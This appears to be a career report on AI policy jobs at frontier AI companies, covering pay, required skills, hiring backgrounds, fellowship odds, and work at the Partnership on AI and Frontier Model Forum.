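| OpenAI | Senior Technical Advisor, National Security Policy | Public policy, close to frontier governance | Advise on severe risks, work with evaluators and AI institutes | 5+ years in AI safety, governance or similar | $136,800–325,000 plus equity |
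| Google DeepMind | Senior Standards and Governance Manager | Frontier governance | Negotiate standards, set up government testing, convene experts | 10 years in policy or communications | $228,000–248,000 plus 20% target bonus |
| Google DeepMind | Governance Manager, Frontier AI Safety and Policy | Frontier governance | Negotiate standards, set up government testing | 7 years in policy, security or AI; 3 years in frontier AI safety | $188,000–205,000 plus 15% target bonus |

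Drafting rules or standards is a large part of four of these jobs: the two at Google DeepMind, OpenAI's agent standards post and Anthropic's cyber post. Two more, OpenAI's Public Policy Manager and Anthropic's strategic adviser, help form the company's positions. In most of the others, staff present positions to officials, candidates or allies, or organise the people who do. Newcomers can therefore still work on unsettled rules, as the argument for early influence requires, but only in a minority of these jobs, all of which call for experience.

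None of the fifteen is mainly a policy research post, although all three companies recruit researchers. Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, FSF Risk Modeling and Governance, DeepMind* job involves leading research for Google's safety framework and pays up to $300,000. The company also has a Frontier Strategy and Governance team that researches the governance of very advanced AI and briefs senior leaders on it. OpenAI's policy staff include empirical social scientists. Its *Applied Scientist, Product Policy Research & Measurement* uses experiments and data from the company's products to study how AI affects well-being, learning and trust. Few researchers elsewhere could get such data, and OpenAI allows outside publication "where appropriate".

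Anthropic has also sought a researcher for its AI & Rule of Law team to study how powerful AI might strain courts, legislatures and elections. The pay was $295,000 to $345,000, and the company wanted either someone with a PhD and a background in law or political science, or a former government official, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $345,000 Job Comes With A Unique Mission*.

### The skills companies ask for most

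The table below shows how many of the fifteen advertisements list each skill as a requirement or a preference. It leaves out skills that appear only in the list of duties. Some of the advertisements are vaguely worded, so another reader's counts might differ by one or two.

| Skill | Posts out of 15 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Building coalitions or outside relationships | 13 | Winning the trust of groups that are sceptical of AI |
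| Translating technical or research material | 11 | Explaining model capabilities to state officials |
| Working across departments and settling differences | 10 | Getting things done without formal authority |
| Writing or drafting | 8 | Regulatory responses, policy briefs, specifications |
| Technical fluency in AI or security | 7 | Judging what a model evaluation does and doesn't prove |
| Knowledge of law, regulation or the legislative process | 6 | Analysing the text of a bill, or knowing campaign finance rules |
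| Security clearance | 2 | Access to classified testing |

Employers ask for social skills most often. All but two posts require some ability to build outside relationships. The exceptions are Anthropic's strategic adviser, who serves colleagues, and its PAC manager. The count for writing is probably too low. For example, Anthropic doesn't list writing among its requirements for the strategic adviser, though much of that job is producing and maintaining documents.

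None of the posts requires a law degree, and fewer ask for knowledge of law than the phrase "policy job" might suggest. The knowledge they ask for varies. OpenAI wants its Public Policy Manager to analyse draft legislation, develop a position on it and support negotiations, while Anthropic's two political posts require a working knowledge of election and lobbying rules.

None of the fifteen posts requires programming, even when it asks for technical fluency. Anthropic says its cyber policy lead needn't write code but should be comfortable with technical material such as classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. OpenAI doesn't need its national security adviser to be a technical researcher, but it wants "solid technical judgment" and the ability to reason about threats and the limits of the evidence.

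Few advertisements mention a security clearance, but those that do could rule out many applicants. OpenAI lists a TS/SCI clearance for its cyber evaluation post, which covers top-secret and specially restricted intelligence. Anthropic prefers its cyber policy lead to have a secret clearance or be eligible for one. Google DeepMind mentions no clearance for either of its posts, although both involve classified evaluations.

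Companies also use advertisements to present themselves well, so they wouldn't mention watering down a safety bill, even if that were the job. OpenAI asks for "genuine care" about technology's effects in several posts, and Anthropic writes of its "intellectual honesty" about AI policy, but a company can use such phrases whatever the job involves. Some wording is also reused: all eight OpenAI posts call for work across teams, which may reflect the company's template as much as the jobs. Requirements that exclude people are better evidence. When OpenAI insists on eight years' experience and credibility with Republicans, it rules out many otherwise good candidates, so it probably does want both.

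### Which jobs need AI expertise

Six of the fifteen posts require no background in AI. They are all five Anthropic posts in the table and OpenAI's agent standards job, where experience of internet protocols and security matters more. Anthropic calls deep AI policy expertise "a plus, not a prerequisite" for its strategic adviser, although some experience with technology policy is important. The PAC manager needs only some exposure to technology policy or politics in the technology industry. The minimum requirements for the Political Programs Lead are all about politics.

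Five more posts, all at OpenAI, call for some knowledge of AI but give more weight to another specialism. The congressional lead should know the main AI debates, for example, and the state and local security lead should be familiar with threats such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Someone who already has the contacts or the security background could probably learn much of this before applying.

The remaining four posts call for more familiarity with AI safety or governance. A core requirement for OpenAI's national security adviser is established trust among AI safety and governance researchers, which is hard to build quickly. OpenAI's Public Policy Manager should understand both severe risks and everyday harms such as fraud. Google DeepMind requires three years' work on frontier AI safety and governance for its governance manager. Oddly, for the senior version of the job, it will accept three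 years in "emerging technology policy" instead.

Anthropic also has policy jobs for AI specialists. The person in its Product Public Policy, Model Development and Research post turns parts of the company's safety framework into proposals for transparency laws. Anthropic wants candidates with a strong understanding of how developers build and evaluate language models and at least eight years in AI or technology policy. The public listing doesn't give a salary.

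Expertise in another technical subject can sometimes replace AI expertise. For its *External Affairs, France* role, Anthropic prefers someone who has worked on AI, but it also counts experience with quantum computing, cryptography or fusion power. Anthropic has also recruited analysts to enforce its rules against using its models for weapons, fraud or cybercrime. It wanted people who had practical knowledge of fields such as biology and explosives and could think like an attacker, according to *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026).

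### Few openings for beginners

None of the fifteen posts is clearly open to someone at the start of a career. Nine ask for a set number of years' experience, from five for OpenAI's national security adviser to 12 for Anthropic's Political Programs Lead, with a median of eight. The other six give no number but describe people with a track record. Job titles and labels can understate the experience required. OpenAI wanted deep experience and an established network when it advertised for a US External Affairs Associate in July 2026, although "associate" often means a junior post. A job board labels Anthropic's model development post, which requires eight years' experience, as "mid-level".

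The stated requirements may be less strict than they look. Anthropic accepts equivalent experience in place of a degree and encourages people to apply even if they do not meet every qualification. Several of its figures, including the eight years of experience for the strategic adviser, are only preferences. Career records would show how often the company hires people who fall well short, but advertisements describe only the candidates it hoped to find.

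Anthropic offers fellowships, but the streams listed on its *Join our team* page include AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and reinforcement learning, which are all technical fields. A beginner in policy would more likely have to start elsewhere, perhaps in a congressional office, political campaign, government department, think tank or consultancy, since these companies accept people with those backgrounds. Someone who wants to do policy work at OpenAI in five or ten years could work in a congressional committee's office until then, and would gain legislative knowledge that they might not get in a junior company job.

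Advertisements can miss both junior and senior jobs. Companies may fill junior posts through internships or personal referrals, and some senior hires never go through an open competition. Cuéllar, for instance, already had ties to Anthropic when he became its head of global affairs. He had served on its Long-Term Benefit Trust since January 2026, Business Standard reported, though that does not show whether the company advertised the post. Anthropic does advertise some senior jobs, and has posted a listing for a Federal Affairs Director to lead its lobbying of Congress, the White House and federal agencies.

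### Pay

Base pay in the fifteen advertisements runs from $136,800 to $345,000 a year. The median of the range midpoints is about $263,000. The lowest midpoint is $196,500, for Google DeepMind's governance manager, and the highest is $320,000, for Anthropic's Political Programs Lead.

The median midpoint of the advertised pay ranges is $295,000 for Anthropic's posts and about $247,000 for OpenAI's. This doesn't show that Anthropic pays more for the same work, because the posts differ in seniority and subject. OpenAI's ranges are also much wider. Its national security adviser could earn anywhere from $136,800 to $325,000, so the midpoint is a poor guide to what a particular person would get. Three of OpenAI's posts, in civil society relations, technical standards and policy development, have the same range of $171,000 to $280,000, which probably comes from a company pay band.

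Expertise in AI governance doesn't bring higher pay in this sample of fifteen posts. The best-paid post is for someone who knows how campaigns work. The four posts that require the most familiarity with AI safety or governance have salary midpoints between about $197,000 and $238,000, while the six that require no AI background have midpoints between about $226,000 and $320,000. Some of the gap comes from the employers, since five of those six posts are at Anthropic.

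Advertised pay for the congressional job at OpenAI has risen. An early advertisement, from when OpenAI still called the department Public Policy, gave a range of $180,000 to $230,000. In February 2026, the range was $171,000 to $280,000, and a later version gave $252,000 to $280,000. The early advertisement described technical skills with generative AI as highly desirable, but the latest one does not mention them.

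Pay outside the United States is harder to find. Both Google DeepMind posts are in London, with Washington as an alternative for the senior one, but the company gives only US salaries, which may differ from London pay. Anthropic offers €215,000 to €255,000 for its external affairs post in Paris, which calls for at least ten years' experience.

All of these figures leave out part of what staff earn. Google DeepMind notes in another advertisement that its US figures exclude bonus, equity and benefits. A 15% bonus would raise its governance manager's pay to about $216,000–$236,000, and a 20% bonus would raise the senior post's pay to about $274,000–$298,000. OpenAI offers equity in all eight of its posts but doesn't state how much.

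Equity could matter more than salary. Forlini reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value the company at as much as $2 trillion. The value of a policy employee's shares would depend on how many the company grants, when, and at what price, details that advertisements don't include. Equity also gives staff a financial stake in the company, and rules on auditing, testing or access to models could lower the company's value. An applicant who wants to work on such rules should therefore ask about equity to learn both what the job pays and how much a strict rule might cost them.

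## Who gets hired, how many compete, and where they go next

The table below lists 16 people who have held policy posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, roughly in order of arrival. "By" before a year means the person had joined by then, and a dash means no later job is known.

| Person | Company | Joined | Earlier career | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark | OpenAI | 2016 | Technology journalist | Co-founded Anthropic |
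| Verity Harding | DeepMind | By 2017 | Adviser to Britain's deputy prime minister; policy at Google | Research on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | 2018 | Researcher at Oxford | Founded an institute for AI auditing |
| Anna Makanju | OpenAI | 2021 | Obama administration official; Meta executive | Another post at OpenAI |
| Allan Dafoe | DeepMind | 2021 | Academic at Oxford; founder of GovAI | – |
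| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | 2022 | Researcher at nonprofits | Founded the AI Futures Project |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | By 2023 | Researcher at GovAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Chris Lehane | OpenAI | 2024 | Clinton White House; Airbnb; political consultant | – |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Anthropic | By 2025 | AI researcher; UK government adviser | – |
| Owen Larter | Google DeepMind | By 2026 | Public policy at Microsoft | – |
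| Ann O'Leary | OpenAI | January 2026 | Chief of staff to California's governor; law firm partner | – |
| Dean Ball | OpenAI | July 2026 | Writer; think-tank researcher; White House adviser | – |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Anthropic | August 2026 | White House; California Supreme Court; head of a think tank | – |
| Jessica Schumer | OpenAI | September 2026 | Obama administration; public policy at Amazon | – |
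| Caulder Harvill-Childs | OpenAI | September 2026 | Georgia state politics; public policy at Meta | – |
| Thomas MacLellan | OpenAI | September 2026 | National Governors Association; cybersecurity companies | – |

### From researchers to political professionals

Seven of the 16 arrived before 2024. Five of those were researchers or writers, and the other two, Harding and Makanju, had both worked in government and then for a large technology company. Brundage, Dafoe and Leung had all worked on AI governance at Oxford, a sign of how small the field was.

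All nine who arrived later had held jobs outside research and writing. Lehane had been Airbnb's policy chief and had worked in the Clinton White House (Tanna, *OpenAI names political veteran Lehane as head of global policy, NYT reports*, 2024). O'Leary had served in the White House, in Congress and at San Francisco's City Hall, according to her former law firm (Jenner & Block, *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI*, 2026). She also advised Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job*, 2026).

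OpenAI's three state policy hires of September 2026 fit the same pattern. Schumer was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers before she ran Amazon's public policy work in New York. Harvill-Childs worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives and then for Meta. MacLellan has more than twenty years' experience in cybersecurity and public policy. According to Curi, the hires are part of Lehane's strategy to get large states to adopt similar rules, which would add up to a national standard without Congress. OpenAI needs people who know how state governments work to carry it out.

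Three recent recruits are harder to classify. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, but he was also known for his newsletter and his research at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to the foundation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026). Cuéllar led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace until July 2026 and co-led a 2025 study that informed California's SB 53, Reuters reported. Rajkumar, who works on international policy at Anthropic, has been both a researcher and an adviser to the British government.

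By this count, companies appear to have moved towards former officials and political professionals, but the jobs differ. Most of the early researchers did policy research or governance work, while most of the recent recruits represent their company to governments. A fairer comparison follows one job over time. At OpenAI, Clark, a former journalist, led policy in the early years, followed by Makanju, a former official, from 2021 and Lehane from August 2024. On that evidence, the change at the top began before ChatGPT came out, and Lehane's arrival moved the role from diplomacy to campaigning. DeepMind barely fits this pattern, because a former political adviser was in charge of policy there by 2017.

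Companies still hire researchers. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where people from that year's fellowships had already found work. Reporters rarely write about such hires, but hiring the daughter of Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, makes the news. Most likely, companies added political staff alongside their researchers, and the new staff are much more visible.

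Hiring someone with a political past can expose the employer to partisan criticism. After OpenAI hired O'Leary, the Trump-aligned activist Katie Miller called the company "Woke AI" and asked why its leaders seemed to oppose the president. OpenAI's head of marketing replied that she herself was a longtime Republican, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations*. The September hires had ties to both parties, which gives each side less reason to object.

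### How senior people get the job

At least three of these senior recruits had a connection to the company that hired them, or an invitation from it, before they took the job. Lehane advised Sam Altman as a consultant when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He joined OpenAI as vice president of public works early in 2024, and by August he had replaced Makanju as head of global policy, Lapowsky reported. A former employee said Makanju had not wanted to move to her new role, which was less prominent. Cuéllar came from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

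Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he had been thinking for some months about joining a frontier company when OpenAI asked whether he wanted the role. He accepted on condition that he could keep publishing his own views without the company's approval. His new team, Strategic Futures, reports to the chief strategy officer and works on OpenAI's internal governance and its proposals for legislation. He told Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that he would focus on shaping both.

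Ball also invited readers of his newsletter to get in touch about working for him, and wrote that they did not need expertise in machine learning or AI policy. This is encouraging for people from unusual backgrounds, though his readers heard about the opening before most other people did.

### The revolving door

Critics worry about the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industry it regulates. Officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it, and companies that hire former officials gain contacts and inside knowledge that their critics lack. The revolving door can also give government expertise it would struggle to develop on its own.

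Most of the former officials in the table did not go straight from government to an AI company. Schumer was at Amazon in between, O'Leary at a law firm, and Cuéllar at Carnegie after his time as a judge. Ball was at the White House in 2025 and, after a short gap, at OpenAI by July 2026. A rule that restricted only an official's first job after leaving government would miss nearly all of these moves.

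The closest ties between companies and government involve board members and advisers, who may have more power than policy staff. In September 2026 OpenAI made Paul Christiano a director of its nonprofit foundation, which oversees the business. Christiano had led AI safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he designed and ran government tests of the companies' models. He still has a government role, as a senior technical adviser at the Commerce Department, and will stay out of any government work related to OpenAI, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026). That promise may not cover tests of competitors' models, though those results also matter to OpenAI.

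Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021, and gave up a place on Anthropic's oversight trust when he joined the government in 2024. Few people have his knowledge of how to test frontier models, so any government seeking that expertise would have had trouble finding someone without industry ties.

Anthropic has recruited at the same level. Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined its board in February 2026, and the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak advises the company. Matt Clifford, a venture capitalist, stepped down as chair of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in September and joined Anthropic, Financial News reported. Academics and policy experts told the outlet they worried that companies were sweeping up key talent.

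People also move from companies into government. Leung, who went from OpenAI to the UK AI Security Institute, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, according to GovAI. Her move gave the government someone who knew how a frontier company makes decisions. Job titles alone can't show whether it also made the government more sympathetic to the companies.

### How many people compete

No applicant counts or acceptance rates have been found for policy jobs at frontier AI companies, and the number of openings is also uncertain. In November 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but those 95 roles include safety and security jobs as well as policy ones. The board may also leave out some policy jobs, because 80,000 Hours selects jobs that it thinks will help with pressing problems, and a job running a political action committee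 might not qualify.

Fellowships that prepare people for AI policy work provide better figures, though only a few publish enough to calculate an acceptance rate.

| Program | Places | Applications | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Seasonal Fellowships, 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | About 0.45% |
| Pivotal Research Fellowship, 2026 | About 25 per cohort | None given | About 3% |
| TechCongress fellowships, 2026 | 15 | None given | None given |
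| IAPS AI Policy Fellowship, spring 2027 | Up to 45 | None given | None given |

GovAI does not publish its acceptance rate, but 81 places for 18,000 applications comes to about one in 220. GovAI's director puts the number of fellows at 74, which would make the rate about one in 240. Some people probably applied to more than one of the year's three cohorts, which would make a typical applicant's chance of getting in that year higher than the rate per application.

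Applications to GovAI nearly doubled from 9,700 in 2024, but applicants' chances of getting in did not get worse, because the number of fellows rose by 125%, according to GovAI. That increase implies 36 fellows in 2024, or an acceptance rate of about 0.37%. GovAI expected to take around 100 fellows in 2026.

The Pivotal fellowship, a nine-week research program in London, accepts about 3% of applicants, and similar programs accept between 1% and 5%, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)* (Häberli, Tilman and colleagues, 2026). If 3% of applicants fill a cohort of 25, around 830 people apply each time. These figures come from the fellowship's organisers, who want more people to apply and so have a reason to present the odds as manageable. They also offer $1,000 to anyone who recommends a successful applicant, probably because strong candidates are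 scarcer than the number of applicants suggests.

Acceptance rates depend partly on how easy it is to apply. Pivotal shortened its main form so that most people could finish it in under an hour. A shorter form attracts more casual applicants, which lowers the acceptance rate but has little effect on a strong candidate's chances.

A comparison from a neighbouring field suggests that GovAI's acceptance rate is not unusual. Tech Policy Press, which publishes journalism and commentary on technology and democracy, received more than 2,200 applications for ten fellowships in 2026, also a rate of about 0.45%. Its fellows write for the public, and the program does not prepare them for company jobs.

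Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a matching rate of nearly 100% for the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in the US government and think tanks. That rate covers people Horizon has already selected and is looking to place, so it doesn't measure an applicant's chance of selection. TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* calls that year's recruitment the program's most competitive yet but gives no numbers.

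None of these rates applies to a company policy post. A fellowship that accepts people with no policy experience will attract far more applicants per place than a job that requires ten years in homeland security. The job may still be harder for a given person to get, because most people who want it don't meet the requirements.

### An illustration of the odds

The numbers in this example are invented. A company advertises one policy post, and 500 people apply. Forty of them meet the requirements and are equally strong. There is also a 30% chance that the company will end up hiring someone it already knows who did not apply through the advertisement. The chance of an offer for each qualified applicant is:

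(openings × share filled through open competition) ÷ qualified applicants = (1 × 0.7) ÷ 40 = 1.75%

The average chance across all 500 applicants is 0.14%, low enough to put people off. But the 460 unqualified applicants have almost no chance, and their number doesn't affect the chances of the 40 qualified ones. If only ten people had been qualified, each would have had a 7% chance, even with 500 applications.

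Applying for several jobs helps. A qualified person who applied for ten posts like this one would have about a 16% chance of at least one offer if the outcomes were independent. They aren't, because interviewers at different companies are likely to notice the same weaknesses. Applicants would benefit from knowing how many qualified competitors they have, but that is probably the hardest figure for an outsider to find out.

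### Ways in for junior people

For beginners, who will find few junior policy posts at the companies, the fellowships differ in whom they suit.

Someone still at university could try Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time online program that runs from September to May. It is open to final-year undergraduates and career changers, and can support those who need three to twelve months to make the change, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Pivotal has taken people as junior as first-year undergraduates.

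GovAI's three-month fellowships centre on a supervised research project, which makes them a natural way into policy research. In 2026 GovAI added a track for people who don't want to be researchers. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists operations and communications staff, program managers and policy engagement professionals among the people the field most needs. The companies' own advertisements broadly match this list.

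The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, also offers a fellowship with a research track and an applied track. The fellowship requires neither technical expertise nor policy experience, and it pays $18,000 or $24,000 for three months. Selection starts with an application, followed by a written task with a short recorded interview, and then a live interview, according to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*.

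TechCongress suits engineers and scientists, whom it places as advisers in congressional offices. Many arrive without any government experience, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (Khan, 2026). Applicants must be US citizens, with an exception for some people brought to the country as children. They need at least two years' full-time work or a recent graduate degree, so a new graduate with only a bachelor's degree can't apply. Reviewers don't see applicants' names in the first round, which should reduce the advantage of good connections.

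About a third of TechCongress fellows go back to industry in more policy-oriented jobs, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. The program has had nearly 140 fellows since 2015, so perhaps 45 have made this move, spread across the whole technology industry. A software engineer could reach an AI company's policy team through Congress, but not many can have done so yet.

Programs open to beginners also attract experienced applicants. One former IAPS fellow had been the second most senior official for manpower and reserve affairs in the US Army. Calvin Duff, listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office and had already completed a GovAI fellowship. People who do one fellowship after another take places that would otherwise go to newcomers, so adding up the places in every program overstates how many new people enter the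 field each year.

Getting into a fellowship is associated with good job prospects and may improve them. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. The rest are mostly studying, in temporary jobs or working in other fields, including AI safety. The 60% includes jobs at government bodies and think tanks as well as companies. It is unclear how many of these fellows would have found such jobs without GovAI, since it selected them from thousands of applicants.

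### Where policy staff go next

Five of the seven early recruits have left the company that hired them, each for a different kind of organization. Clark helped start Anthropic, a competitor, and Leung joined the government. Harding went to a university. Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which argues for independent audits of frontier companies. Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a much-discussed scenario of how very powerful AI might arrive.

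These careers are good evidence that people who take a policy job at a frontier company can later leave the industry. Brundage now works on checking companies from outside, and Leung's institute checks them for a government. Most of the recent recruits arrived in 2026, so there are no comparable moves to count among them yet.

It is harder to say how much the company job contributed. Brundage and Leung were well regarded in AI governance before they joined OpenAI, and they might have reached similar positions from a university or a think tank, as other people did. Ball went to the White House from think-tank research and writing, and worked for OpenAI only afterwards. Cuéllar influenced California's law on frontier AI before he became an Anthropic executive. In both cases the company hired someone who had already built a reputation elsewhere, whereas the career-capital argument would lead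 a newcomer to expect the company job to build the reputation.

Ball said he joined because he had come to believe that frontier companies would shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about AI governance, and that he could not develop his ideas further without seeing one of these companies from the inside. He added that this reflected his particular career and that other people could do good work outside. If he is right about the companies' role, inside experience will be worth more to people who join now than it was to those who joined in 2016.

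### The people missing from the records

Judging this route by the careers in the table introduces survivorship bias, because the table includes only people who got a job at a frontier company and then became prominent enough for others to write about. It leaves out someone who applied eight times without success, or someone who spent three years updating briefing papers at OpenAI and then left for a bank.

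The lists that organisations publish have the same problem. 80,000 Hours, which wants to encourage employees of frontier companies to use their position to shape the future of AI, says there are dozens of examples of current and former employees doing so, and names Leung and Kokotajlo. Fellowships name the alumni who went to well-known institutions. GovAI's 60% is more informative because it is a share of all its former fellows, but it still leaves out the people behind roughly 17,900 unsuccessful applications.

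The bias makes policy jobs look easier to get than they are, and more likely to lead to something important. It may also skew the comparison between early and late recruits. People remember the researchers who joined OpenAI early partly because of what they did after leaving. A forgotten lobbyist or office manager from 2018 would not be in the table, so the early teams may have been less scholarly than they look.

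A better record would start with everyone who joined one company's policy team in a given year and follow them for five years, including those who left the field. The companies could compile it from their personnel files. GovAI has begun a similar record for its fellowships, a database of what alumni did next, and plans to use it to improve how it selects and supports fellows.

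## Working at the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum both employ people to work on rules for the whole AI industry without representing any one company. Companies help fund both bodies, but the two have different members and cover different subjects.

| | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2016 | 2023 |
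| US tax status | Charity, 501(c)(3) | Business association, 501(c)(6) |
| Members | Over 100 companies, charities, universities and media organisations | Six companies |
| Board | Equal numbers from companies and non-profits | Delegates from the member companies |
| Funding | Company contributions and philanthropic grants | Members' fees |
| Main subjects | Work, human relationships with AI, inclusive design, safety | Biological and cyber risks, security, safety frameworks |

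### Money and control at the Partnership

Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple joined a few months later. Grants from these companies supported it at first, according to the Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* page, and companies that join now make an annual contribution. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as charitable gifts towards its general costs, so a company can't use that money to commission a particular study. Foundations contribute too. In 2020 Luminate, a philanthropic organisation, committed $500,000 over two years, and an older Partnership list of funders includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

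These rules limit a company's influence over any one project, but they don't make the Partnership independent of companies, because a company that dislikes the results can leave and stop paying.

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require its board to have as many directors from non-profits as from companies. Directors approve the overall strategy but don't decide what a project recommends. They also approve every new partner, so the companies on the board have a say in which of their critics may join. An older board list in the Partnership's *Meet the Team* includes people from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, and from the American Civil Liberties Union, Harvard and the MacArthur Foundation.

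The Partnership has over 100 partners in 17 countries, according to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme on AI standards. It gained 13 partners in 2025 and set up a European Steering Committee, according to its annual report for that year.

### From working group to published guidance

According to the Partnership on AI's website, its staff invite input from companies, academics, charities and media organisations and combine it into practical guidance. They then try to get organisations to adopt the guidance, and they also use it to inform public policy.

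Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* went through this process. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that other products build on. Staff worked on the guidance with people from companies, universities and charities, published a version in October 2023 and took public comments until January 2024. The recommendations depend on what a model can do and how it is released, so developers of small specialised models get a shorter list than frontier developers. The guidance recommended that frontier developers begin with staged releases and restricted access rather than let anyone download the model. This was delicate because Meta, one of the partners, was publishing its models for download. In 2024 the Partnership followed up with separate work on how the services that host openly released models, and the businesses that adapt them, could reduce the risks.

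The Partnership itself decides what to publish, and its partners contribute but "never individually dictate". Staff can therefore publish advice that some partners dislike, and a company can belong to the Partnership without promising to follow any of its guidance.

### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership hoping to influence how companies behave, and left in October 2020. It wrote in its resignation letter that it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly, and that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, which a body that includes technology companies was unlikely to support.

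The Partnership's governance rules mostly address companies' control over what its guidance recommends, which an evenly split board and unrestricted funding can help to prevent. Access Now complained instead that companies took too little notice of civil society, and none of those rules obliges a company to act on what it hears. One resignation doesn't show that the other charities felt the same way, and many stayed. Still, a person who takes a job at the Partnership should expect much more control over the wording of a document than over what companies do with it.

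### Who runs the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and intend to contribute. These criteria exclude universities, charities and most AI companies.

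Each member has a delegate on the board, and at least five of the six delegates listed in the report work in policy, public affairs or responsible AI. They include Owen Larter of Google DeepMind and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy. The Forum's staff therefore answer to people who hold senior policy jobs at the member companies. Someone who wants to set the Forum's priorities may have a better chance at a member company than on the Forum's staff.

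The Frontier Model Forum originally planned a larger role for outsiders. In its founding statement, *Our purpose*, it promised to set up an advisory board with a diversity of backgrounds "over the coming months". In 2024, an earlier version of *Our mission* still described a global advisory board as planned. The current version describes only an executive director, Chris Meserole, and a board of company representatives.

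The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. At the median pay in the fifteen company advertisements, $3 million would pay only 11 people and leave almost nothing for workshops or rent.

### Reports, grants and shared secrets

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports published by the end of July 2026. Four of the reports came out between April and August 2025 and explain how to carry out a safety framework. They cover how to assess a model's capabilities, where to set risk thresholds, which safeguards to use and how outsiders can check the work. The fifth, from February 2026, applies the same approach to cyberattacks.

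Some of the briefs deal with questions that a company would find awkward to settle alone. If a developer finds that its model can help with part of the work of making a pathogen, publishing the details might help an attacker, but keeping them secret leaves other developers and officials uninformed. The Forum's March 2025 brief on reporting proposes publishing some results, sharing some only with trusted experts and keeping the rest private. It drew on meetings the Forum held every two months with biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies.

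The Forum also funds research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that the four founding companies set up in late 2023 with philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and over $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Another went towards about 1,000 prompts for testing models on bacterial threats. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that ran it, announced in June 2025 that the institute was closing. A small staff now manages the remaining money and plans to spend it on narrow, urgent research problems.

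Companies also use the Forum to exchange information they don't want to publish. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement covering weaknesses in models, threats from attackers, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if Anthropic's staff discover a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, they can warn OpenAI's staff before criminals try it on OpenAI's models. Competitors have to be careful about such contacts because of antitrust law. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

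The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had since shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that the Forum planned to try the arrangement with other frontier companies. It gave no figures for how much each company had shared. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell what happens if a member withholds something.

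### What staff at the two bodies do

Jobs at the Forum combine the work of an editor and a conference organiser. The duties of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Manager*, the more junior of two safety posts, include reviewing research, drafting memos for experts to read before a workshop, taking part in interviews at the member companies, and doing some basic administration.

Suppose one company tightens its safeguards when a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, while another waits until the model can help a trained biologist. In the memo, the manager would set out both rules and the evidence for each. Experts from the companies would debate the rules at a workshop, and the manager would record where they agreed and help draft a brief they could all accept. The Forum published such a brief in May 2025, on the industry's emerging consensus about a core threshold for biological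 risk.

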